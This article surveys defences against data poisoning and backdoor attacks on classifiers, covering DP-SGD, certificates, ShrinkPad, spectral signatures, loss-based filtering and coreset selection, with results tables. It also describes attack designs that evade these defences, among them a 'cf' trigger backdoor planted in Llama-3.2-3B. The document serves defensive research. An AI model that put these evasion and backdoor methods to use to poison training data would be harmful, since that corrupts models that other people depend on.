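Ordinary gradient descent updates the weights after each small batch of examples. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, adds clipping and noise. Each step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of about *B* training examples.
2. Compute the gradient *g*<sub>*i*</sub> separately for each example *i* in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit *C* shrinks to length *C* and keeps its direction: *ĝ*<sub>*i*</sub> = *g*<sub>*i*</sub> · min(1, *C* / ‖*g*<sub>*i*</sub>‖).
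4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to the total: *G* = Σ *ĝ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *N*(0, *σ*²*C*²).
5. Update the weights: *w* ← *w* − *η* · *G* / *B*, where *η* is the learning rate.

After the last step, the defender computes the total privacy loss across all steps, expressed as an *ε* for a chosen *δ*. More noise lowers *ε*, and more steps raise it.

The guarantee needs both clipping and noise. Clipping stops any one example from shifting the total by more than *C*, and the noise hides a shift of that size. If *C* is 1 and *σ* is 3, a poisoned image with a gradient of length 20 contributes a vector of length 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for every weight.

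Clipping should affect poisoned examples more than clean ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared gradients from poisoned and clean examples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one experiment they put a white square in the corner of 1% of the training images and labelled them all "coat". They found that poisoned examples produce longer gradients than clean ones, that these gradients point in different directions, and that both differences grow with the strength of the poison. A dress labelled "coat" conflicts with what the model has learned from other dresses, so its error is large. The model soon classifies most clean images correctly, so their gradients become short.

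This protection weakens when many poisoned examples have the same effect. In a batch of 128 images with a poisoning rate of 5%, about six are poisoned. Clipping limits the influence of each one, but all six push the weights towards the same link between trigger and target label, as do the poisoned images in later batches. The noise points in a new random direction at each step, so it partly cancels out over thousands of steps, while the push from the poisoned images accumulates.

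### How many poisoned images does the guarantee cover?

The definition covers a change to one record. To cover *k* poisoned images, the defender can apply it *k* times, changing one image each time. This is called group privacy, and it gives

> Pr [ *M*(*d*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ *e*<sup>*kε*</sup> · Pr [ *M*(*d′*) ∈ *S* ] + *δ* · (*e*<sup>*kε*</sup> − 1) / (*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1)

The factor grows exponentially with the number of poisoned images. *Data Poisoning Against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) likewise concludes that private training resists an attacker who can poison only a few items, but that this protection weakens as the number of poisoned items rises.

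The attack success rate (ASR) is an average of such probabilities over the test images, so the same limit applies to its expected value. The table starts from an ASR of 0.44%, which Zeng and colleagues measured for a CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor. It uses *ε* = 1 and leaves out *δ*, which would only loosen the limit.

| Poisoned images | Factor *e*<sup>*k*</sup> | Highest ASR consistent with the guarantee |
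|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 20 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 148 | 65% |
| 6 | 403 | 100% |
| 25 (Narcissus) | 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 100% |
| 2,500 (the 2×2-square example) | about 10<sup>1086</sup> | 100% |

The guarantee rules out nothing from the sixth image on. A stricter budget of *ε* = 0.1 raises that threshold to 54 images. The defender would need an *ε* of about 0.0009 to keep the factor for 2,500 images down to 10.

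Such a model would be almost useless, because the guarantee applies to poisoned and honest images alike. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats. If changing 2,500 images can hardly affect the model, then it can't learn much about cats from 2,500 honest pictures of them either. A better algorithm can't remove this conflict, so a formal guarantee of this kind can protect only against groups of images much smaller than those the model needs to learn from.

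### What clipping and noise achieve in practice

DP-SGD often stops far more poison than its guarantee covers. Du and colleagues tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits. Their attack inverted four pixels in the bottom-right corner of an image and changed its label to the next digit, so a marked 3 was labelled "4". They trained a small network from scratch with *C* = 1 and several levels of noise.

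| Poisoning rate | ASR with no defence | ASR with clipping only | ASR with clipping and noise (*σ* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47.85% | 0.23% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 97.12% | 0.35% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 98.1% | 0.30% | 0.39% |

The attack success rate was below 0.5% in every private or clipped run, including those with other clipping limits. In the runs shown, clean accuracy fell by one to two percentage points from about 99%.

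The column for clipping alone shows that the backdoor disappeared just as completely without noise. Training without noise gives no differential privacy at any *ε*, so the formal guarantee can't explain this result. Hong and colleagues likewise found that DP-SGD can make a model more robust to poisoning at settings that give no meaningful privacy. Jagielski and Oprea (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy is not itself a defence and owes much of its success against poisoning to the robustness of the learning algorithms.

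The same training can also help a defender find the poison. If the model never learns the poisoned examples, its error on them stays high, so the defender can rank the training set by error and inspect the examples with the highest error. Du and colleagues scored this ranking on a scale where 100 means every poisoned image comes before every clean one. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the score was 14.85 for an ordinary model, which had learned the backdoor and so had low error on the poisoned images. The score was 95.33 for a model trained with clipping alone.

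MNIST is an easy case, and the attack was unusual. The model must recognise both the digit and the mark to answer with the next digit, which is probably harder to learn than a single target label. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report a harder test in their paper on *Amulet*, a software library for testing how defences affect different risks. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to classify the sentiment of 67,349 short texts. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf", inserted at a random position, and every poisoned text had the same target label. Each figure is an average over five runs.

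| Poisoned texts | ASR with no defence | ASR with DP-SGD, *ε* = 8 | ASR with DP-SGD, *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.1% but failed at 5%, although Du and colleagues reported an attack success rate of only 0.3% on MNIST at that higher rate. A study that tested only one of these rates would have misjudged the defence at the other.

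Waheed and colleagues connect the pattern to group privacy, which correctly predicts that protection declines as the poison increases, but not how much poison the attack needs to succeed. With 67 poisoned texts and *ε* = 1, the group-privacy factor is already about 10<sup>29</sup>, yet the attack still failed. Group privacy also suggests that *ε* should have a very large effect, but lowering it from 8 to 1 changed the ASR by less than five percentage points at every poisoning rate. The results better fit their other explanation, that clipping and noise suppress a small set of outliers, but a limit on individual examples doesn't restrain 3,367 texts with a common gradient direction.

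To measure this gap between guarantee and practice, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning attacks to estimate how private DP-SGD is. Ignoring *δ*, if *k* poisoned examples raise the probability of some result from *p* to *p′*, then *ε* must be at least ln(*p′*/*p*) / *k*. A failed attack doesn't prove that *ε* is small, however, since a better one might succeed.

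### The 2023 comparison of private training methods

By 2023, studies of DP-SGD as a backdoor defence disagreed. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) investigated why. They used a BadNets attack with a 4×4 patch, which gave images from one class (the base class) another class's label, and measured ASR only on test images from the base class. For CIFAR-10, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers on the poisoned data. Without a defence, this model had a clean accuracy of 91.24% and an ASR of 98.1%.

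Their poisoning percentages are shares of the base class, so they look larger than the poisoning rates in other papers. Poisoning 50% of a CIFAR-10 class means 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set, and 10% of a class is 1% of the training set.

At *ε* = 1, DP-SGD reduced the ASR to almost zero when the attacker poisoned no more than 10% of the base class, though accuracy dropped by about ten points. The ASR rose when the attacker poisoned more. Razmi and colleagues then fixed the poison at 10% of the class and looked for the loosest budget that kept the ASR at or below 1%. For DP-SGD this was *ε* = 2, with a clean accuracy of 88.67%, only 2.57 points below the undefended model.

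Besides *ε*, the optimiser, learning rate and clipping limit strongly affected how much accuracy the defender lost for a given fall in ASR. More noise doesn't always give more protection. With a low learning rate, strong noise and a small clipping limit, the backdoor sometimes survived. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could then hardly learn ordinary images but still learned the trigger, which is conspicuous and always the same.

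This sensitivity probably explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. It is also a problem in practice. Razmi and colleagues chose settings that combined high accuracy with a low ASR, but a real defender has to choose by accuracy alone and may pick settings that leave the backdoor in place.

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, in which 200 "teacher" models train on separate parts of the data and vote on labels for a "student" model. It did best without noise, when the student used only labels on which enough teachers agreed. This version gives no differential privacy, which again suggests that the robustness comes from limiting the influence of a few examples and that privacy itself isn't necessary. PATE also needs separate unlabelled images for the student, so they set aside a fifth of the training data.

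ALIBI, another method in the comparison, protects only the labels, by adding noise to them. It kept the ASR at or below 1% with an accuracy of 89.53%, slightly better than DP-SGD. But its formal guarantee doesn't cover backdoors, because the attacker changes the images too. Noisy labels are also unlikely to help against clean-label attacks.

### Certified protection

A certificate proves that no attacker within a stated limit could have changed the prediction for one test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from DP-SGD and makes better use of the privacy guarantee than the *e*<sup>*kε*</sup> formula does.

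The defender trains many models on the same data with fresh random noise each time and lets them vote on the test image. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be a lower estimate of the winning class's share of the votes and *p*<sub>2</sub> an upper estimate of the runner-up's share. Let *δ*(*ε*) be the smallest *δ* for which the guarantee holds at each *ε* when the attacker adds or removes *R* training examples. The prediction is certified if

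> max<sub>*ε*</sub> *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup> (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *δ*(*ε*)) + max<sub>*ε*</sub> *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup> (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − *δ*(*ε*)) > 1

The first term is the winner's lowest possible share under attack, and the second is the lowest possible combined share of all classes except the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner stays ahead even in the worst case. Older methods used a single pair of values from the curve *δ*(*ε*). The improvement comes from using the whole curve and from treating each mixture of additions and removals separately. The paper also reports that an earlier certificate for DP-SGD ignored how the group's influence grows with *R*, and it compares its results with a corrected version of that certificate.

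The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, batches of 128, a clipping limit of 1 and noise of *σ* = 3. Training usually lasted eight passes over the data. With this much noise and such small batches, a simple calculation based on the normal distribution is close to the exact one and gives a rough estimate of what the certificate covers.

On CIFAR-10, eight passes take 3,125 steps, and each image enters a batch with a probability of 128/50,000. Adding or removing *R* images therefore shifts the outcome of training by at most

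> *R* × (128 / 50,000) × √3,125 / 3 ≈ 0.048 *R* standard deviations

For one image, this corresponds to an *ε* of about 0.15 at *δ* = 0.00001, a very strict privacy budget. If 99% of the models vote for the same class, the winning margin is 2.33 standard deviations, so the certificate holds for up to 48 additions or removals. With these values, the *e*<sup>*kε*</sup> formula would give a limit of about 25.

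Altering an existing image counts as one removal and one addition, so 48 changes amount to 24 altered images. That is just short of the 25 that Narcissus needs, and about a hundredth of the 2,500 in the 2×2-square example. Even this much protection requires near-unanimous votes. To show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of models agree, the defender has to train about 460 models and find that they all agree. The paper acknowledges this burden but notes that the defender can train the models in parallel and ahead of time.

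A certificate against changes to the training data already guarantees that a triggered image receives the label that training on clean data would have given it. The paper also certifies that small changes to the test image won't change the label, by adding Gaussian noise to the image before classification. One of the MNIST experiments allows a total change of only 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of 1. An ordinary patch is therefore far outside the limit, and the combined certificate suits faint triggers better.

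### Accuracy and the role of pretrained networks

Private image training can come within three points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it starts from a network trained on other images. Razmi and colleagues reached 88.67% this way. The 2026 certificates also rely on a pretrained network, and they use 50 altered copies of each training image. They keep the network's normalisation layers fixed, which preserved much more accuracy than replacing them, the usual practice in private training. The loss can also be small for language models, where Waheed and colleagues measured drops of at most 2.0 points at *ε* = 8 but up to 7.6 at *ε* = 1.

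The pretrained network weakens the claim that DP-SGD needs no clean data. The defender has no clean set for the task but must trust a network that someone else trained on about a million images. In their tests, Razmi and colleagues did not train the feature layers on the poisoned images, so the backdoor could form only in the last layers. If the pretrained network already contains a backdoor, DP-SGD does not guarantee protection, since it limits only the influence of the new training data.

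DP-SGD can provably protect against a few poisoned images, or a few dozen with major drawbacks. In tests, it has also worked against larger amounts, up to roughly 0.1% of the training set on the language model and 1% or more on the image tasks. A defender who doesn't know how much poison the data contains can't tell whether it falls within that range. The results support DP-SGD most strongly when an attacker contributes a small part of a very large dataset. In federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) describes weak differential privacy as a lightweight defence without a strong formal guarantee.

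### How ShrinkPad disrupts a trigger

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, describe ShrinkPad, the input-shrinking defence, as three steps. For a 32×32 image and a shrinking size of four pixels, the defender:

1. shrinks the image to 28×28 pixels, blending neighbouring pixels;
2. places it at a random position on a black 32×32 background;
3. gives the result to the model to classify.

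The model can still recognise a truck after this, because it has seen trucks of many sizes in many positions. But in a typical attack the trigger has the same appearance and position in every poisoned image, so the model isn't trained to recognise it anywhere else. Li and colleagues tested this with a 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%.

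The shrunken image can take 5 × 5 = 25 positions on the background. Only one puts its bottom-right corner in that of the frame, and only four leave it within one pixel of there in both directions. Shrinking also blurs the square and makes it smaller. The square's appearance matters as well as its position. When Li and colleagues darkened its grey pixels, the ASR fell sharply, but brightening them had no such effect.

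They tested ShrinkPad on two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, with three attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and network | ASR, no defence | ASR, shrink by 2 | ASR, shrink by 4 | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, shrink by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, VGG-19 | 100 | 22.7 | 1.6 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| BadNets, ResNet-34 | 100 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Blended, VGG-19 | 100 | 40.8 | 1.8 | 91.5 | 88.3 |
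| Blended, ResNet-34 | 100 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| Label-consistent, VGG-19 | 95.6 | 67.1 | 3.7 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| Label-consistent, ResNet-34 | 98.7 | 24.2 | 4.8 | 93.1 | 89.9 |

Shrinking by four pixels cut the ASR by more than 90 percentage points in all six cases and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Two pixels were often too few. Li and colleagues also tried flipping the image from left to right. This worked against BadNets and Blended but did nothing against the label-consistent attack, whose trigger looks the same after a flip.

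Two details of the tests favoured the defence. The "Blended" trigger was the same small square at 20% opacity, so the results don't show how well ShrinkPad works against a pattern that covers the whole image. More importantly, Li and colleagues randomly cropped the training images before they stamped the trigger on them, which kept the trigger in the same place. A victim who downloads a poisoned dataset would crop the images after the attacker has stamped them, so the trigger would move by a few pixels from one training pass to the next. The model might then learn to recognise the trigger in several positions, which would make ShrinkPad less effective.

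### Attacks that survive ShrinkPad

An attacker can exploit the same point deliberately. Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned images before training, so that the model learned to respond to the trigger at many positions and sizes. They call this an enhanced attack. With four-pixel shrinking in place, enhanced BadNets still had an ASR of 100% on both networks. Enhanced Blended reached 98.7% and 99.5%, and the enhanced label-consistent attack reached 90.9% and 98.7%.

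The attacker doesn't need to know how far the defender will shrink an image. Random values from a plausible range are enough, so the defender's randomness gives little protection. In the shorter version of their paper from 2021, Li and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack is easy to design once the attacker knows the transformations. They add that attackers usually don't have this information, but their own enhanced attack shows that a good guess is enough.

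The enhancement slightly lowers ASR when there is no defence. On VGG-19, the label-consistent attack's ASR fell from 95.6% to 86.0%, probably because it gave the model fewer poisoned images from which to learn a trigger that keeps moving. The ASR of BadNets and Blended barely fell.

Some attackers would prepare their triggers in this way even if nobody used ShrinkPad, because a sticker on a real stop sign appears at different sizes and positions depending on where the camera is. When Li and colleagues printed triggered images and photographed them from different distances, the standard BadNets model classified them correctly, while the enhanced model chose the target label every time. An attack that works on physical objects is therefore likely to survive ShrinkPad.

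A transformation can also serve as the trigger. In *BATT* (2022), Xu, Li and colleagues rotated 5% of the training images by 16 degrees and gave them the target label. They rotated the rest by random angles of up to 10 degrees and kept their labels, so that only a large rotation would activate the backdoor. A second version shifted the poisoned images six pixels to the right and the rest by a random distance of up to three pixels. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.70% for rotation and 99.66% for shifting. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, it was above 99.9% for both.

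Xu and colleagues didn't test ShrinkPad, but it should affect the two triggers differently. Shrinking and moving an image don't change its angle, so a 16-degree rotation stays intact. The shifted trigger is less likely to survive. After four-pixel shrinking, a six-pixel shift becomes a shift of between 3.25 and 7.25 pixels, depending on where the image lands. This is always outside the range that the model learned to ignore, but it is often well away from six pixels, and the ASR falls as the shift moves away from that value.

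The attack requires more of the attacker than a poisoning rate of 5% suggests, because it alters every image in the training set. In this form, it could be carried out by someone who publishes a whole dataset, but not by someone who contributes a few images to a large scraped collection. It can also survive clean-set defences. On GTSRB, Neural Attention Distillation reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.21% but left both versions of this attack at 99.99%.

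ShrinkPad is still useful to the customer of a prediction service, because it should stop an attacker who used a fixed patch and took no precautions. But the customer can't tell whether the attacker took precautions, because clean accuracy after shrinking is about the same either way.

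## What else can be done with only the poisoned training set?

DP-SGD and ShrinkPad treat all images alike, poisoned or clean. A defender can also try to sort the poisoned training set, so that the model learns labels only from images that are probably clean. Without trusted images for comparison, the defender has to assume something about how poisoned images behave during training. Attackers have found ways to break most of these assumptions.

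### Removing outliers in feature space

An image network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and its last layers then choose a label from them. Because the trigger is the best clue to a poisoned image's label, training strengthens the features that respond to it. Among all the images labelled "cat", the poisoned ones should then form a separate group. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find them. The defender:

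1. trains an ordinary model on the whole poisoned set;
2. takes each class in turn, computes the feature vector *R*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) of every image in it, and subtracts the class average *R̄*;
3. finds the direction *v* along which these vectors vary most;
4. scores each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction, *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> = ((*R*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *R̄*) · *v*)²;
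5. removes the images with the highest scores from every class and trains a new model on the rest.

A poisoned group far from the average adds a lot of variation in its own direction, so *v* tends to point towards it. When Tran and colleagues added stamped planes to the class "bird", the largest singular value, which measures the variation along *v*, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 90%. Removing the outliers often eliminated all the poison, and the new model misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a model trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison.

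The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, because the method removes 1.5 times that many from each class. With a limit of 500, it removes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 15% of the training set, and most of the removed images are clean. If the limit is too low, some poisoned images stay in the training set.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the two groups are separable:

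> ‖*μ*<sub>clean</sub> − *μ*<sub>poisoned</sub>‖² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*

Here the two *μ* are the average feature vectors of the clean and poisoned images in a class, *σ* is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. With 5,000 clean images, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart for 250 poisoned images, and about 35 apart for the 25 images of a Narcissus attack. The condition for the guarantee is therefore harder to meet when the attacker uses less poison, although the method can still work without the guarantee.

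There is good evidence that ordinary attacks produce separate groups. Huang and colleagues plotted the features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images and found a distinct cluster under both BadNets and the label-consistent attack. But removing outliers doesn't always work. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested Spectral Signatures against a dirty-label attack with a 5% poisoning rate. The model's accuracy on triggered images was 13.63% with the defence and 12.92% without it. Researchers still use the technique, for example in the federated-learning defence *SCRUB-FL* (2026).

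### Attacks that avoid separation

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, designed attacks to keep poisoned images from forming a group. The attacker adds the trigger to some extra images but keeps their correct labels, much as WaNet's noise mode does with random warps. Because the trigger alone no longer determines the label, the model has to combine it with the rest of the image, and the features of poisoned images stay closer to those of clean ones.

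This would normally weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker varies the trigger between training images and uses a stronger one at test time. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) sets up one version, Adaptive-Blend, by dividing a faint pattern into 16 pieces and leaving out a random half of them in each training image. The pattern's opacity is 15% in training and 20% at test time. Without a defence, the ASR in the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment was still at least 95%.

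### Unlearning what the model learns too fast

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, look instead at how quickly a model learns. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the many different appearances of a cat. The team poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data.

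Deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly only on average, so some of them still have a high loss, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. If training goes on too long, many clean images also reach a low loss. Li and colleagues therefore change the training in two stages.

The first stage keeps clean images from reaching a low loss. For an image with loss ℓ, the model minimises

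> sign(ℓ − *γ*) · ℓ, with *γ* = 0.5

A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. Training lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above this threshold, and raises it again if it falls below. Clean images stay near the threshold, but poisoned images tend to fall below it because their loss drops quickly. The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.

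In the second stage, the model minimises

> (average loss on the remaining images) − (average loss on the isolated images)

The minus sign trains the model to get the isolated images wrong, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label. Because the poisoned images share a trigger, the defender doesn't have to find all of them. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the training set was enough even when half of it was poisoned. But the method isolates 1% of any dataset, so it also unlearns clean images when there is no poison.

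The assumption fails for attacks that the model learns slowly. WaNet is one, probably because of its noise mode. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue found in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* that many more of the isolated images were clean under WaNet than under most other attacks. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran Anti-Backdoor Learning five times on CIFAR-10 with *γ* fixed at 0.5, WaNet's ASR averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the defence must have worked almost completely in some runs and failed in others. Adaptive-Blend's ASR was 62%.

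*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack success rate of only 2.2% for Anti-Backdoor Learning against WaNet. However, Gao, Bai and colleagues tuned the defence's settings for each attack, which a real defender can't do.

### Learning features without labels

Decoupling-Based Defence also sorts images by their loss, but it keeps those with the lowest loss and treats the rest as suspect. Anti-Backdoor Learning does the opposite. Both can work because poisoned images have a low loss only in a model that has learned the trigger, as in Du and colleagues' ranking by error.

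Huang and colleagues first train the network's feature layers by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. They use SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give different images different features. No label connects the trigger to the class "cat", and the alterations often damage the trigger too. In plots of the features, poisoned images lay among images of their true class.

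The defender then freezes the feature layers and trains only the final classifier, on all the images with their labels. The features of stamped trucks are now close to those of thousands of correctly labelled trucks, so the classifier fits the label "cat" badly. Huang and colleagues use a loss function designed for data with wrong labels, which widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images. They keep labels only for the half of the training set with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 that half is 25,000 images, which leaves a wide margin for error when only 2,500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned.

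In the last stage, the defender fine-tunes the whole network by semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled images together. The defender keeps the labels on the trusted half and removes them from the other half. The many clean images in the unlabelled half can still improve the features, and a stamped truck without a label no longer trains the model to answer "cat".

Huang and colleagues left out some of these steps to test which ones matter. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10, and the clean accuracy is from the BadNets runs.

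| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended | ASR, label-consistent | ASR, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92 | 100 | 98.25 | 99.19 | 98.64 |
| All stages, but features learned with labels | 93.66 | 100 | 99.93 | 98.50 | 98.40 |
| Self-supervised features, ordinary loss, no fine-tuning | 82.25 | 5.20 | 12.19 | 5.87 | 9.48 |
| The same with the loss for wrong labels | 82.34 | 5.12 | 6.24 | 5.43 | 7.08 |
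| The same, then retraining the classifier on the trusted half | 78.94 | 4.02 | 3.70 | 1.44 | 5.87 |
| Full method | 92.41 | 0.96 | 1.73 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The defence had no effect on BadNets when the network learned its features with labels, even though every later step was the same. Such features already respond to the trigger, so the poisoned images probably had some of the lowest losses and passed the filter. Self-supervised features removed most of the backdoor by themselves but lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and the semi-supervised stage recovered most of those points.

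The result for the label-consistent attack is harder to explain, since its poisoned images show cats and are labelled as cats. The filter may still reject many of them because the attacker has distorted them to look less like cats. A clean-label attack whose images look typical of their class, such as Narcissus, would be a harder test.

### When poisoned images cluster without labels

Huang and colleagues tried to break their own defence by optimising a whole-image trigger to make poisoned images cluster even under self-supervised learning. The attack success rate was 99.70% without the defence and 1.02% with it. They suggest that the attack failed because the trigger was fitted to the attacker's network and worked badly on the defender's.

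That was a weak test, because the older input-aware attack breaks the defence. This attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. Gao and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% against Decoupling-Based Defence on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They blame the second stage, which trains the classifier on all the poisoned labels. Liu and colleagues blame the first stage, because the poisoned images still form a cluster after self-supervised learning. The two explanations are compatible, because the classifier can learn a backdoor from the poisoned labels only if the features distinguish triggered images from the rest.

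Zhao and Wressnegger confirmed the failure, with an ASR of 99.82% on CIFAR-10. They also measured an ASR of 96.69% for the Low Frequency attack, which adds a smooth pattern that cropping and colour changes probably don't damage much. But the same defence held Adaptive-Blend to 6.06%, perhaps because that attack hides poisoned images in features learned with labels, and the defence doesn't sort images by such features.

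On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images each, all seven attacks that Zhao and Wressnegger tried had an attack success rate of at least 96% against Decoupling-Based Defence. The poisoning rate may be part of the reason. At 5%, the attacker relabels about 5,000 images to a class that normally has 500, so around nine in ten images with the target label are poisoned, and the classifier learns that label mostly from mislabelled images. This can't be the whole explanation, since the defence worked on a 30-class subset of ImageNet where poisoned images also outnumbered clean ones in the target class.

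### Starting from ten clean images per class

Adaptively Splitting Defence, from Gao and colleagues, needs the untrusted training set and a very small clean set of ten images per class. It divides the data into a clean pool, used with its labels, and a polluted pool, used without them. The clean pool starts with only the trusted images and grows while the model trains on both pools by semi-supervised learning.

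1. At first, the defender repeatedly adds the images with the lowest loss in each class. Taking some from every class stops the small pool from becoming unbalanced.
2. Once the model is reasonably accurate, the defender takes the images with the lowest loss in the whole training set, whatever their class. This lets in fewer poisoned images from the target class.
3. Finally, the defender looks for clean images that are hard to classify, such as an unusual cat. These have a high loss, as poisoned images do. To tell them apart, the defender copies the model, trains the copy on all the labels for one pass, and measures how far each image's loss falls. The images whose loss falls least join the clean pool, and the defender discards the copy.

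Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, the last step uses the speed of learning, but only after the model has learned to classify images without the trigger. The copy quickly learns that the trigger means "cat", but one pass of training barely improves its classification of an unusual cat. Without this step, accuracy stayed at about 80% in a test with a poisoning rate of 20%. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the full method kept the ASR at or below 1.7% for six attacks, including the input-aware one, with an accuracy of at least 93.1%.

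Gao and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at the last step, with a trigger designed to make the model's error fall at the same speed on poisoned and clean images. The ASR was 1.4%. As in Huang and colleagues' test, the attacker had optimised the trigger on a different network from the defender's.

### Keeping the images that the model finds hard

Zhao and Wressnegger use no clean images. They select a coreset, a part of the training set that can train a model almost as well as the whole. Many selection methods favour images about which the model is uncertain, because it learns more from them. A model soon becomes certain about poisoned images, so these methods tend to exclude them. A coreset also doesn't need to include every clean image, so the defender can leave out any image that might be poisoned.

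Their measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives class *c* the probability *p*<sub>*c*</sub>, the entropy of its prediction is

> *H*(*x*) = − Σ *p*<sub>*c*</sub> · log *p*<sub>*c*</sub>

With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 when the model considers all classes equally likely, and 0.08 when it gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly. Choosing images by their entropy at a single point in training often selected many poisoned images. The defender therefore trains the model for ten passes before recording any entropies. After each of the next 40 passes, the defender rescales the entropies to a range from 0 to 1, and then averages each image's values across those passes.

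This average was enough against Blended but not against WaNet, which the model learns more slowly. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore add a step after each pass to make the model less confident on images that are already hard for it. The defender briefly trains it on those images with softened labels, which on CIFAR-10 give the correct class a probability of 19% and every other class 9%. The model remains confident on most poisoned images, so the gap widens.

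Finally, the defender trains a new model on only the images with the highest average entropy, called the coreset. The method determines the coreset's size automatically, and on CIFAR-10 it was 54% to 58% of the training set. The coreset contained almost no poison under most attacks, but under Adaptive-Blend 0.54% of it was poisoned, or about 150 images.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared their method on CIFAR-10 with Adaptively Splitting Defence, which had its 100 clean images. The poisoning rate was 5%, except in the label-consistent attack, which poisoned half of the target class. ISSBA and the input-aware attack both use a different trigger for each image, but ISSBA's triggers are invisible. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

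| Attack | Accuracy, Adaptively Splitting | ASR, Adaptively Splitting | Accuracy, coreset | ASR, coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.56 | 1.39 | 94.38 | 1.00 |
| Blended | 93.31 | 5.50 | 94.62 | 0.77 |
| Label-consistent | 92.92 | 1.30 | 94.51 | 0.88 |
| Input-aware | 93.42 | 2.25 | 94.30 | 1.22 |
| WaNet | 92.63 | 17.29 | 94.13 | 0.89 |
| ISSBA | 92.80 | 2.26 | 94.66 | 1.22 |
| Low Frequency | 93.72 | 5.66 | 94.06 | 3.04 |
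| Adaptive-Blend | 93.24 | 34.84 | 94.37 | 5.71 |
| Average | 93.20 | 8.81 | 94.38 | 1.84 |

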